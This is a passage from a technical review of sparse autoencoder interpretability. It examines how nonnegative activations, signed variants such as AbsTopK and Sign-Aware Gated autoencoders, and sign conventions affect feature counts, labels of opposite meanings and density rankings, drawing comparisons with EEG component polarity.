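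With p above 2, the network responds less to a mixture than to a pure direction of the same length. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as either direction alone to have the same effect, which is about 5% longer when p = 2.3. That is small next to a 70-fold difference in sensitivity. If the formula also holds for mixtures of many directions, which they did not test, an even mixture of 100 would have to be 35% longer. A quadratic ruler also can't single out more independent directions than the activations have dimensions, and a dictionary usually has many more atoms than that.

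No fixed unit of length can measure a feature's effect if the effect isn't proportional to length. Small perturbations often have almost no effect until they reach a certain size, and larger ones can produce a different kind of behavior. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found this when steering with a Qwen latent whose most strongly activating texts contained statements such as disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a coefficient of 500, the model replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative, philosophical voice, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, none of the answers contained the disclaimer.

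## Is nonnegativity a sign convention or a claim about the features?

A ReLU autoencoder never gives a latent a negative activation. For some sources, this constraint only picks the sign, as the conventions of independent component analysis do, but for others it changes how many latents the dictionary needs and what each one represents.

### One-sided and two-sided sources

Suppose a source measures how much Hebrew a passage contains, so its value is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest. For this one-sided source, requiring z ≥ 0 only chooses between the atom d with positive activations and the atom −d with negative ones. Requiring positive skewness makes the same choice in independent component analysis.

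A two-sided source takes both positive and negative values. A single nonnegative latent with atom d reproduces only the positive ones, so the dictionary adds another latent with atom −d to form an antipodal pair:

zd = ReLU(z)d + ReLU(−z)(−d)

A signed latent z with decoder direction d can be replaced by two nonnegative latents with directions d and −d, because zd = ReLU(z)d + ReLU(−z)(−d). If z = −2, the first term is 0 and the second is 2(−d). At most one latent in the pair is on at a time, and the pair has the same L1 penalty as the signed latent because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. A ReLU encoder can compute the pair by using row e and bias c for one latent and −e and −c for the other. The replacement also works with TopK, since keeping the k largest values among m exact antipodal pairs gives the same output as keeping the k largest absolute values among m signed latents.

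A nonnegative dictionary with 2m latents can therefore represent everything a signed dictionary with m latents can. With only m latents, it may miss one end of some sources.

Whether a source is two-sided also depends on where its zero is. If we add 3 to a source that ranges from −3 to 3, it ranges from 0 to 6, and one nonnegative latent can represent it, with the bias b absorbing the shift. Nonnegativity alone therefore doesn't force a standard autoencoder to give a two-sided concept two opposite atoms, contrary to what Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK*. However, the shifted latent is on for almost every input, and whether a pair is better depends on how much this adds to the sparsity penalty.

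### The penalty puts zero at the median

Dorrell solves this problem exactly for data in one dimension, where each input is a single number x. The dictionary can have any number of latents and the penalty is L1.

A unit-length atom in one dimension can only be +1 or −1. If several latents share an atom, a single latent with their combined activation gives the same reconstruction and penalty, so the optimum needs at most two latents, one per direction. Two opposite latents should never be active together, because lowering both activations by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the reconstruction. We still have to find b.

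Let c be the distance between an input and b. The latent pointing from b towards the input has to cover this distance. As in the earlier calculation of shrinkage, its best activation is c − λ/2, or 0 if c is below λ/2. Substituting this into the loss gives the cost of the input:

- λc − λ²/4 if c is above λ/2
- c² if c is at most λ/2

When λ is small, the terms in λ² hardly matter, and the average loss is close to λ times the average distance from b, which is smallest when b is the median. If more than half of the inputs lie above b, moving b up brings it closer to more inputs than it moves away from, so the average distance falls until as many inputs lie above b as below it.

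Each side of b that holds data more than λ/2 away then needs its own latent. Take the values −4, −1, 0, 2 and 8, whose median is 0. Ignoring shrinkage, either a pair of latents or a single upward latent can reconstruct them without negative activations. The pair, with b = 0, has activations of 4, 1, 0, 2 and 8, for an average penalty of 3λ. The single latent would need b = −4 to cover all the data, giving activations of 0, 3, 4, 6 and 12 and an average penalty of 5λ.

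Dorrell proves that giving an outlying cluster, such as many inputs near 8, its own latent would bring no gain. In a simulation with ten available latents, only two became active. The result also applies to ordinary sparse autoencoders, because a ReLU encoder can compute the optimal activations, ReLU(x − b − λ/2) and ReLU(b − x − λ/2).

A single latent is enough when more than half of the inputs share the smallest or the largest value, because the median then lies at that end of the data. We can call such a source "one-sided", and this definition doesn't depend on where we first put the zero. The amount of Hebrew in ordinary web text is one-sided because nearly all inputs contain none.

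In more than one dimension, the best b for small λ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. With unlimited latents, the optimum needs one latent for each ray from b to data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. With signed activations, two latents would have been enough, one for each line of the cross.

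### A property present on 60% of inputs

Suppose x represents a binary property, with x = 1 when a passage is in English and x = 0 when it is not. If 60% of inputs are in English, the median is 1, so b is 1. No data lie above 1, so the dictionary needs only a latent that points down. That latent is active on the 40% of inputs that are not in English. Anyone who looked at its top examples would label it "not English" and give its density as 40%.

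The reason is the cost. Ignoring shrinkage, a latent for presence has an average penalty of 0.6λ and a latent for absence 0.4λ. With λ = 0.3, minimizing the full loss gives:

| | Latent for absence | Latent for presence |
|---|---|---|
| Best value of b | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Activation when on | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Density | 40% | 60% |
| Average loss | 0.105 | 0.146 |

The penalty determines which state counts as zero, and nonnegativity then determines the direction of the atom. If we allowed negative activations, we could replace the atom −1 and activation 0.75 with the atom +1 and activation −0.75, so we could again choose the sign freely. But b would still be near 1 and the latent would still be zero when the passage is in English, so the latent still would not record presence.

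The outcome also depends on the mix of training data. If English made up 45% of the inputs instead, the optimal dictionary would have a latent for English with a density of 45%. The network under study could represent language the same way in both cases. If a researcher found "English" in one dictionary and "not English" in another, the difference might come only from the text used to train the dictionaries.

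Dorrell's result is about the L1 penalty. If a small penalty counted active latents instead, the best b would be the most common value rather than the median, because every input that differs from b turns a latent on. The two values are the same for a binary property but can differ for other sources. Suppose a source equals 0 on 40% of inputs and is spread evenly between 1 and 2 on the rest. With a small counting penalty, the best b is 0, which requires one latent with a density of 60%. With an L1 penalty, the best b is the median, about 1.17, which requires two latents.

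### Dense pairs in trained autoencoders

Language models contain signals that look two-sided in this sense. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied the densest latents in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, the words and word pieces the model reads. Dense latents are typically active on 10% to 50% of tokens.

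To look for antipodal pairs, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other. They multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder rows by that of the two atoms, and took each latent's largest product as its score. An exact pair scores −1 × −1 = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but they checked that scores near 1 occurred only when both cosines were near −1. Most latents with a density above 30% scored above 0.9. Denser latents also tended to score higher in TopK autoencoders that they trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, so the pairing is not specific to JumpReLU.

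Gao and colleagues had an earlier explanation for such pairs. They often found latents with nearly opposite atoms among the ten densest in GPT-2 small. The less dense one always seemed uninterpretable, and they conjectured that it existed to cancel spurious activations of the other, as a symptom of failed optimization. This would require both latents to be active at the same time. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that most latents active on more than 10% of tokens have an opposite partner with which they never co-occur. Cancellation cannot explain those pairs, but splitting a two-sided source at its median would produce them.

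Sun and colleagues also tested whether the training procedure creates dense latents. They took a TopK autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new one had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents didn't have this effect. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The model's activations therefore vary along these directions on a large share of tokens. The experiment doesn't show that the two latents of a pair stand for two features.

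Changing the activation function tests that more directly. According to Dorrell, Sun and colleagues found that the pairs disappear when the autoencoder selects latents by absolute value and lets them be negative. The pairs could also disappear if their two ends were separate features that happened to point in opposite directions, because a signed autoencoder could merge them to save a latent. But the result does show that the activation function, not the model, determines the number of latents in the pair.

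Some of the signals behind these latents have no natural "absent" state. In one of Sun and colleagues' pairs, the combined activation closely follows the entropy (uncertainty) of Gemma's next-token prediction. Another such signal is position in the text. Gao and colleagues found that one of the two densest latents in GPT-2 small (about 40% dense) is more active later in the text, and the other (about 35% dense) is more active earlier. Zero uncertainty and the first position are possible values, but most inputs are far from them, so an L1 penalty would not put b there.

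Not every dense latent belongs to such a pair. At layer 25 of Gemma, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress tokens starting with a particular letter. These latents' antipodality scores vary widely, and the paper's examples have densities between 11% and 16%. This fits Dorrell's analysis too, because a source that is zero on 85% of inputs needs only one latent if it never goes below zero. Density makes a pair more likely, but the source also has to extend in both directions from its median.

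The analysis also predicts that a latent for the absence of a common property should point against the bias, as in the example of English text. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose atoms are closely aligned with the decoder bias. But they plotted the absolute value of the cosine, so the plot doesn't show which latents point against the bias and which point along it.

Merging a trained pair into one signed latent is only an approximation. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90 and the atoms are 18 degrees from opposite. Replacing one atom with the exact opposite of the other would shift its contributions by almost a third of their length.

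An antipodal pair may also lie along an arbitrary line. The workshop paper found that autoencoders trained from different random starts learn different dense latents that span the same subspace. When signals are almost always active, sparsity does little to rule out rotated mixtures of them. Sun and colleagues also raise the possibility that dense latents span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions. An antipodal pair is therefore good evidence that activations extend both ways from b, but weaker evidence that the line through the pair is a feature.

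### Do signed activations work better?

Zhu and colleagues show that nonnegativity is a separate assumption from sparsity. In their derivation, each of the usual activation functions returns the best compromise between staying close to the encoder values and satisfying a sparsity rule. An L1 penalty gives a shifted ReLU, a penalty on the number of active latents gives JumpReLU, and a limit of k active latents gives TopK. In all three cases, they have to add the condition z ≥ 0 separately.

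Dropping the nonnegativity condition from TopK gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k encoder values with the largest absolute value, along with their signs. If the encoder values are 3, −5 and 1 and k = 1, TopK keeps 3 and AbsTopK keeps −5. Sign-aware Gated autoencoders also allow negative activations.

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The dictionaries had 16 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error for most sparsity levels.

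AbsTopK also came first in all eight settings on two tests of whether switching off latents removes one concept and leaves others alone. Spurious correlation removal measures how well removing latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, as in Brzozowski and Chung's test of aligned training. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents for a concept harms a classifier for that concept but not classifiers for others. AbsTopK averaged 0.25 on spurious correlation removal and 0.32 on targeted probe perturbation, while TopK averaged 0.19 and 0.26.

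AbsTopK's results are less uniform on the other four tasks, which cover unlearning, feature absorption, separating attributes of the same entity, and probing with a few latents. It came first in 24 of the 32 comparisons, tied in one, and was beaten in seven. On probing at layer 20 of Qwen, for example, it scored 0.81, below both TopK (0.84) and JumpReLU (0.83). Zhu and colleagues nonetheless write that it wins across the whole suite.

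They also steered Qwen and Gemma towards refusing harmful requests and measured how much general knowledge the models lost. At layer 12 of Gemma, steering with any of the three autoencoders raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 19 to about 70. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 52.2 to 51.3 with AbsTopK and to 49.1 with TopK. AbsTopK performed about as well as a direction computed from labeled examples, which supports the idea that refusal is easier to control along a signed axis.

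All these comparisons give AbsTopK and TopK the same number of latents. Since m signed latents can replace 2m nonnegative ones, some of AbsTopK's advantage may come from extra capacity. Comparing AbsTopK with a TopK dictionary twice as large would test this.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reported different results. They wanted autoencoders that learn the same dictionary every time, and tested AbsTopK as one step towards this. They ran the tests on two kinds of synthetic data and on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. The similarity in the table is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from different training runs. It ignores signs because signed activations bring back the sign freedom of independent component analysis.

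| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Similarity, TopK | Similarity, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, atoms spread evenly | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic, atoms in clusters | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK reduced the error by 29% and 15% on the synthetic data but raised it by 7% and 8% on the real activations. The synthetic result is unsurprising because Nelson and colleagues built the data from 4,096 atoms with coefficients that are positive or negative equally often. A nonnegative dictionary would need 8,192 latents to represent them all, but the one tested had 4,096. If real features were mostly two-sided in the same way, TopK should have been at a similar disadvantage on Pythia and DINOv2.

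Any nonnegative code with k active latents is also a valid signed code, so with ideal activations the best signed reconstruction is at least as good as the best nonnegative one. The signed dictionary's higher error must therefore come from the encoder or from training, and it doesn't prove that real features are one-sided.

The encoder is a plausible cause. In a TopK autoencoder, the encoder value for "Hebrew" can be −3 on a passage of English poetry without any effect. In an AbsTopK autoencoder, that value could displace a latent with a value of 2 and subtract the Hebrew atom from the reconstruction of a passage with no Hebrew in it. To avoid this, the encoder would have to return values close to zero on all passages without Hebrew, which is harder for a linear encoder. When Nelson and colleagues gave a signed autoencoder an encoder with five refinement steps and also penalized overlap between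 atoms, its error fell to 0.148 on Pythia and 0.191 on DINOv2, below that of TopK. They didn't train a nonnegative autoencoder with the same improvements, so we can't tell how much signed activations contributed.

The two groups' results also conflict on practical tasks. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, AbsTopK scored 0.330 on spurious correlation removal and TopK scored 0.381. On targeted probe perturbation, AbsTopK scored 0.031 and TopK scored 0.043. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the spurious correlation test may favor TopK because the test sets latents to zero, which has a clear meaning as "absence" in a TopK autoencoder. But Zhu and colleagues ran the same kind of test and found that AbsTopK scored higher.

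Dictionary size is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Nelson and colleagues' dictionaries had only about 5 times as many latents as dimensions, while Zhu and colleagues' had 16 times as many. A smaller dictionary should benefit more from storing two ends in one latent. Nelson and colleagues point to differences in training, and they also used a smaller k relative to the number of dimensions. The most consistent evidence for AbsTopK in their study is that it made dictionaries more reproducible on all four datasets.

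### The case for nonnegativity

Dorrell calls nonnegativity a common but non-essential choice that reflects the idea that components contribute in one direction. This idea seems right for many features that researchers look for. A passage can mention the Golden Gate Bridge or not, but it's hard to say what the negative of mentioning it would be. If most features are like this, a signed dictionary leaves half of each latent's range unused or fills it with something unrelated.

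Sun and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how common two-sided sources are. At layer 25, the 21 dense letter latents make up 20% of all dense latents, so there are about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of roughly 16,000. Even if all of these dense latents had partners, merging the pairs would free only about 50 latents, or 0.3% of the dictionary. Dense latents are also more common in the last two layers, which include layer 25, than in the middle of the model.

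Two-sided sources can also be sparse. One that is positive on 1% of inputs, negative on another 1% and zero otherwise would give two latents with a density of 1% each. If such sources were common, many sparse latents would have high antipodality scores. Since the scores rise strongly with density, sparse two-sided sources are probably not common. The score could miss some, because a large dictionary may divide one end of a source among several specialized latents, none exactly opposite to the other end. Still, these numbers make it hard to accept Nelson and colleagues' statement that opposing atoms halve a dictionary's capacity in practice. They also fit the finding that signed activations didn't improve the reconstruction of Pythia.

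Concepts that are opposites in meaning may not have opposite atoms. Zhu and colleagues illustrate AbsTopK with a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Suppose that, measured from b, a model represents "man" as (3, 1) and "woman" as (−3, 1), where the second coordinate marks that the word refers to a person. A nonnegative dictionary can give each word its own unit-length atom, so each word activates one latent, with an activation of 3.16. A dictionary with a signed gender axis needs the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each word activates both, with absolute activations that add up to 4. The L1 penalty and the number of active latents are therefore both lower with a separate latent for each word. The gender axis is only better by these measures if it saves latents elsewhere, for instance by also separating "king" from "queen".

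With an L1 penalty, the usual reading of zero as "absent" is safe only for properties that are present on fewer than half of the inputs. For a more common property, as in the example of English text, zero means "present", so setting the latent to zero inserts the property instead of removing it.

Researchers can check individual latents by looking at the values that the ReLU sets to zero. Sun and colleagues did this for latents that track position, by projecting the model's activations onto each atom instead of using the latent's own activation. If the projections cluster at one value with a tail on only one side, nonnegativity has only fixed a sign. If they spread smoothly in both directions, the latent represents only one half of a two-sided quantity. The check is imperfect in a large dictionary because the atoms are not all orthogonal. A strongly negative projection onto the atom for Hebrew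 could come from an unrelated feature whose atom points partly in the opposite direction.

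## Do the positive and negative ends of a feature have a meaning?

Suppose a signed latent with the atom (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 2 on an enthusiastic film review and −3 on a hostile one. Anyone who labels it "positive sentiment" claims that enthusiasm is the positive end, that different inputs activate the two ends, and that those inputs have opposite meanings.

In a signed code, we can choose either end of a feature to be positive. Flipping the atom to (−0.6, −0.8) changes the activations to −2 and 3 but leaves the contributions at (1.2, 1.6) and (−1.8, −2.4). The two reviews stay on opposite sides of zero whichever sign we choose. We can't determine from the signs whether the two ends have opposite meanings. For that, we need evidence about which inputs activate each end or how each end affects the network.

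A label stays correct after a sign flip only if we attach it to the contribution, as in "a contribution in the direction (0.6, 0.8) means positive sentiment". If the rule were instead "a positive activation means positive sentiment", the flip would relabel the hostile review as enthusiastic. When researchers copy labels between signed dictionaries by matching atoms on absolute cosine similarity, a matched pair may point in opposite directions. The labels for the two ends then have to be swapped.

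### The polarity of EEG components

In an EEG, each independent component has a scalp map, which gives its strength at every electrode, and a time course. The map is the atom and the time course is the source, so both can change sign together without altering the recorded voltages.

Miyakoshi, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *One out of ten independent components shows flipped polarity*, examined 13,144 components from resting recordings of 212 people. The positive peak dominated in 90.9% of the maps. This seems to reflect a convention of their software, EEGLAB, which starts every map with a positive peak, rather than a fact about brains. They reason that starting every map with a negative peak would leave about 91% of the maps negative, with inverted time courses.

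An automatic classifier attributed fewer than 35% of the components that changed sign during the calculation (9.1% of the total) to the brain, compared with more than 50% of the others. This difference is not an artifact of the sign convention, because whether a component changes sign doesn't depend on which sign it started with. Many of the maps that changed sign seem to come from sources parallel to the scalp, which produce both a positive and a negative peak. The two peaks may be so similar in size that a small change determines which one is larger.

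*Multivariate cross-frequency coupling via generalized eigendecomposition* notes that a component's sign doesn't affect analyses of power, which depends on the square of the signal, but is needed to tell peaks from troughs. The paper describes a way to choose the sign by correlating the component with the filtered recording at the electrode where the map is strongest, then flipping the component if the correlation is negative. This ties the sign to a measured voltage, although the paper warns that the sign can still be wrong.

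Averaging across people also requires consistent signs, because a response of 5 in one person and −5 in another would cancel. Miyakoshi and colleagues suggest choosing the sign to match a known response where there is one. For example, the P300 is a positive wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after certain stimuli, so a component that produces it should have a positive waveform at that time. Resting recordings contain no such event, and Miyakoshi and colleagues know of no way to justify one sign over the other in those recordings.

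### Labels that say "promotes" or "suppresses"

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If we ignore the layers in between, a latent with activation z and direction d changes the logit of token t by z(uₜ · d), where uₜ is the token's output vector. Researchers often list the tokens with the highest and lowest values of uₜ · d and say that the latent promotes the highest and suppresses the lowest.

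Suppose uₜ · d is 0.5 for "are" and −0.5 for "is", and the activation on some input is −2.

| Description | Activation | Label read from the atom | Change to "are" | Change to "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed latent | −2 | Promotes "are", suppresses "is" | −1 | +1 |
| Same latent, signs flipped | 2 | Promotes "is", suppresses "are" | −1 | +1 |
| Nonnegative pair, atom d | 0 | Promotes "are", suppresses "is" | 0 | 0 |
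| Nonnegative pair, atom −d | 2 | Promotes "is", suppresses "are" | −1 | +1 |

In a signed code, flipping the signs of an atom and its activation swaps the two lists of tokens but doesn't change the effect on the output. The label in the first row is wrong on this input, where the latent lowers the logit of "are". A correct label has to include the sign of the activation, as in "promotes 'is' when negative". In a nonnegative code, a latent can only push in the direction of its atom, so the label holds whenever the latent is active. An exact antipodal pair of atoms then has opposite labels, and counting them as two findings would count the same line twice.

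Whether a feature "suppresses" a token also depends on where zero is set for changes in the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so raising every logit except that of "is" by 2 has the same effect as lowering the logit of "is" by 2. A token becomes less likely when its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average change across all tokens. A negative value of uₜ · d is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for suppression.

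The same issues arise for a language model's own neurons, each of which adds its activation times an output vector. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) distinguishes prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, from suppression neurons, which lower them, and partition neurons, which raise the logits of one group and lower those of another. The logit effects of prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis across the vocabulary, but their skewness is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Neither statistic changes when all the logits shift by the same amount. Flipping the sign of the output vector reverses the skewness but not the kurtosis, so in a signed code it would turn a prediction neuron into a suppression neuron. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, never falls below about −0.17, so the distinction between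 these two types of neuron is mostly real rather than a sign convention.

Many newer models use gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes one in OLMo-7B that promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if positive. Flipping a gated neuron's sign reverses its linear input vector and its output vector but not its gate, so the cosine similarity between the two reversed vectors stays the same. Gerstner and Schütze therefore classify neurons by this similarity. If it is clearly positive, the neuron tends to add more of what it detects, and if it is clearly negative, the neuron tends to remove it.

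Another solution is to label both ends. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives each neuron one description for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. After a sign flip, both descriptions remain correct if they are swapped too. The paper determines the activation's sign from the linear input vector, since the gate signal is mostly positive. This can fail when the gate signal is slightly negative, which reverses the sign of the activation. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that usually removes "again" from the prediction but, for this reason, reinforces it in some contexts.

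### One latent with two sides

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built an autoencoder with signed latents and then tested whether the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings. For each latent, the encoder computes the projection t = d · (x − b) and a gate value π = αt + β, with α > 0. The activation function, Bi-Jump-ReLU, has a threshold on each side:

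- z = ReLU(g₊t + m) if π > δ₊
- z = −ReLU(−g₋t + m) if π < −δ₋
- z = 0 otherwise

If α and both gains g are 1, β and m are 0, and both thresholds δ are 2, then projections of 3, 1 and −5 give activations of 3, 0 and −5. As in other Gated autoencoders, the sparsity penalty applies only to the gate.

This design has the same sign freedom as independent component analysis. If we negate d and β and swap the two thresholds and the two gains, every activation changes sign and the training loss stays the same. Wieciech and colleagues sort some of the strongest latents into "bipolar", "positive-only" and "negative-only". A flip leaves a bipolar latent bipolar but turns a positive-only latent into a negative-only one, so only the distinction between the last two labels is a convention.

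Even the two thresholds are partly redundant. Thresholds of 3 and 1 with β = 0 turn the latent on for the same inputs as two thresholds of 2 with β = −1. One shared threshold and one shared gain worked about as well in their tests, and they recommend this as the default.

The autoencoders were trained on activations from a middle layer of Pythia-1B and a middle layer of SmolLM3-3B. These activations were the outputs of the MLP (the layer's block of neurons) and the attention block, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which all blocks add. The table compares signed autoencoders with 16,384 latents to nonnegative Gated autoencoders of twice the width and of the same width, with about 64 active latents per token. R² is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, and changes in dead latents are in percentage points.

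| Activations | R², against twice the width | Dead latents, against twice the width | R², against the same width | Dead latents, against the same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | −74 | +0.017 | −48 |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −35 | −0.008 | −26 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54 | +0.0001 | −2 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | −82 | +0.013 | −52 |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −62 | −0.006 | −57 |
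| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −41 | −0.002 | +10 |

The signed autoencoders matched the reconstruction quality of nonnegative autoencoders that had twice as many latents. But the wider autoencoders often had mostly dead latents. On Pythia's MLP output, about 74% of the 32,768 nonnegative latents were dead, which left roughly 8,600 in use, while almost all of the 16,384 signed latents were in use. The signed autoencoder therefore had nearly twice as many working latents. This makes the comparison weak evidence that one signed latent can replace two nonnegative ones, though it is good evidence that this training method keeps latents from dying.

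One signed latent replaced two Gated latents on synthetic data built from 128 two-sided sources. A signed autoencoder with 128 latents had the same error as a Gated autoencoder with 256, while a Gated autoencoder with 128 had 30% higher error. Real activations may contain far fewer two-sided sources.

Wieciech and colleagues also counted the latents with at least 32 active tokens on each side, the minimum they required to measure the scale of both sides. In the half-width signed autoencoders, the share ranged from 8% on SmolLM3's residual stream to 77% on its MLP output. In AbsTopK autoencoders of the same width, it was always between 90% and 100%. For the same Pythia MLP outputs, the shares were 28% and 100%, respectively. The share therefore depends heavily on the activation function and can't be read as the proportion of features that are two-sided.

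### A blinded test of opposite meaning

To test whether the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 two-sided latents, 25 from each of the six half-width signed autoencoders. For each side, they collected 12 text excerpts, eight with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest. They highlighted the activating token but removed the activation values and any indication of which side was positive.

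Two language models then acted as judges. Each described the two sides separately before classifying their relation as opposite, related but not opposite, unrelated or unclear. Item order and the sign of each latent varied randomly between the judges, so the arbitrary choice of sign could not bias the result.

The judges agreed on a classification for 135 latents and found opposite meanings in only two, or 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.7%. The controls gave similar results:

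| Two sets of excerpts | Number sampled | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Two sides of a Sign-Aware latent | 150 | 64% |
| Sides of two random latents | 30 | 65% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 30 | 59% |
| Nearly antipodal pair of Gated latents | 30 | 63% |

None of the random pairings counted as opposites either. The team's preregistered prediction that signed latents would do better than random pairings failed. One of the rare exceptions, on Pythia's residual stream, was active on concrete, countable nouns at one end and abstract plural nouns at the other. Both judges independently described this contrast.

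The judges' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both sets of excerpts came from the same side of one latent, the judges recognized a relation in only 9 of 12 cases, though they identified all four clear opposites included as a check. A bigger limitation is that both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable in only 36% of the signed latents. Even among the roughly 50 latents that met this standard, two opposites would be only about 4%.

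Examples chosen without such controls can be misleading. One of the team's bipolar latents activates on text about the advocacy group Parent Revolution at one end and on text about companies owned by Rupert Murdoch at the other. These topics are not opposites, though it's easy to invent a story that connects them. Wieciech and colleagues caution that they selected these examples and did not blind them.

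The training objective can lead unrelated features to share a latent. If two features never occur together, are equally common and equally strong, and have unit directions with cosine similarity c ≤ 0, the best single atom for both points along the difference between their directions. Using it for both features loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites, 25% for c = −0.5 and 50% for perpendicular directions. Sharing a latent therefore loses least when the features point in opposite directions and rarely occur together, whatever they mean. When latents are scarce, sharing may be worthwhile even if the loss is considerable.

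### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

Wieciech and colleagues also tested whether the two sides of a latent have opposite effects. For 146 of the 150 latents, they set the activation to each of seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, on 12 new excerpts where the latent was active. At each extreme, they recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their score is minus the correlation between the two lists of changes, so it is 1 if the effects are exactly opposite and −1 if they follow the same pattern.

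The average score was 0.83. Scores were between 0.92 and 0.97 at the three places in Pythia, and 0.80, 0.52 and 0.80 in SmolLM3. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Pushing the activations equally far in both directions along a random line gave scores of −0.35 to −0.49, because both pushes mainly degraded the predictions in similar ways. A single signed latent therefore works as a two-way control, even though its two sides rarely have opposite meanings.

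This is somewhat expected, because the change in a token's log-probability is roughly Jh + Kh², where h is the distance moved along an atom and J and K are constants. Reversing the direction changes the sign of Jh but not of Kh². With Jh = 3 and Kh² = 1, for example, the changes are 4 in one direction and −2 in the other. A high score means that the linear term dominates for most of the tokens that change, which was true for the atoms but not for random directions. The score does not measure which texts activate either side.

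Pairs of nearly antipodal Gated latents scored much worse, from −0.38 to −0.71. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that such a pair does not implement one axis. But nonnegativity alone can't explain the result. If the atoms are exactly opposite, raising the second latent adds the same vector as making a signed latent more negative, so equal doses on the same text must have equal effects. The tested pairs must have differed from this ideal, either in their directions or in how the intervention set their activations. For example, if two unit atoms have a cosine similarity of −0.5, each has a component of length 0.87 that opposes the other atom and a perpendicular component of length 0.5 that both share. Raising either latent pushes the network the same way along the shared component.

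The effects of a shared latent can also suggest a relation that the network doesn't use. Suppose the positive side is active on legal text and the negative side on baseball reports, because the directions for law and baseball happen to be roughly opposite. Increasing the activation would then tend to make legal words more likely and baseball words less likely, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network represents law as the opposite of baseball.

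Features with opposite meanings can also have opposite effects on a model's output. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes two neurons that help a language model choose between singular and plural verbs. One has a mean activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and promotes "are", "were" and "have" over "is", "was" and "has". The other is active after singular subjects and has the reverse effect. Singular and plural are opposites in grammar, and both the inputs that activate these neurons and their effects on the output match that opposition.

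The same circuit also contains neurons whose inputs and effects point in different directions. One is active after plural subjects, with a mean activation of 1.36, but pushes the prediction away from plural verbs, so it would be labeled "plural" based on its inputs but "singular" based on its effect. Replacing the activation of any one of these opposing neurons with its average increased the model's preference for the correct verb form by 2.7% to 7.0%. Similarly, the suppression neurons in GPT-2 are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years is therefore active far more often just before a year, so the label "suppresses years" would describe its effect but be a poor guide to the texts that activate it.

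## Do density rankings and orderings depend on convention?

The density of a latent is the fraction of inputs on which it is active, so it depends on what counts as active. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) follows the usual rule that a latent is active when its activation is above zero. Multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change whether it is above zero, so under this rule rescaling changes neither a latent's density nor its place in a density ranking.

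### A fixed cutoff brings scale back

If a researcher excludes weak activations by counting only those above a fixed cutoff, density depends on scale. Suppose latent P has an activation of 0.5 on 20% of inputs and 3 on another 10%, while latent Q has an activation of 2 on 20% of inputs, and both are zero otherwise.

| Description | P, above 0 | Q, above 0 | P, above 1 | Q, above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
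| Both atoms have length 1 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| P's activation times 4, its atom divided by 4 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |

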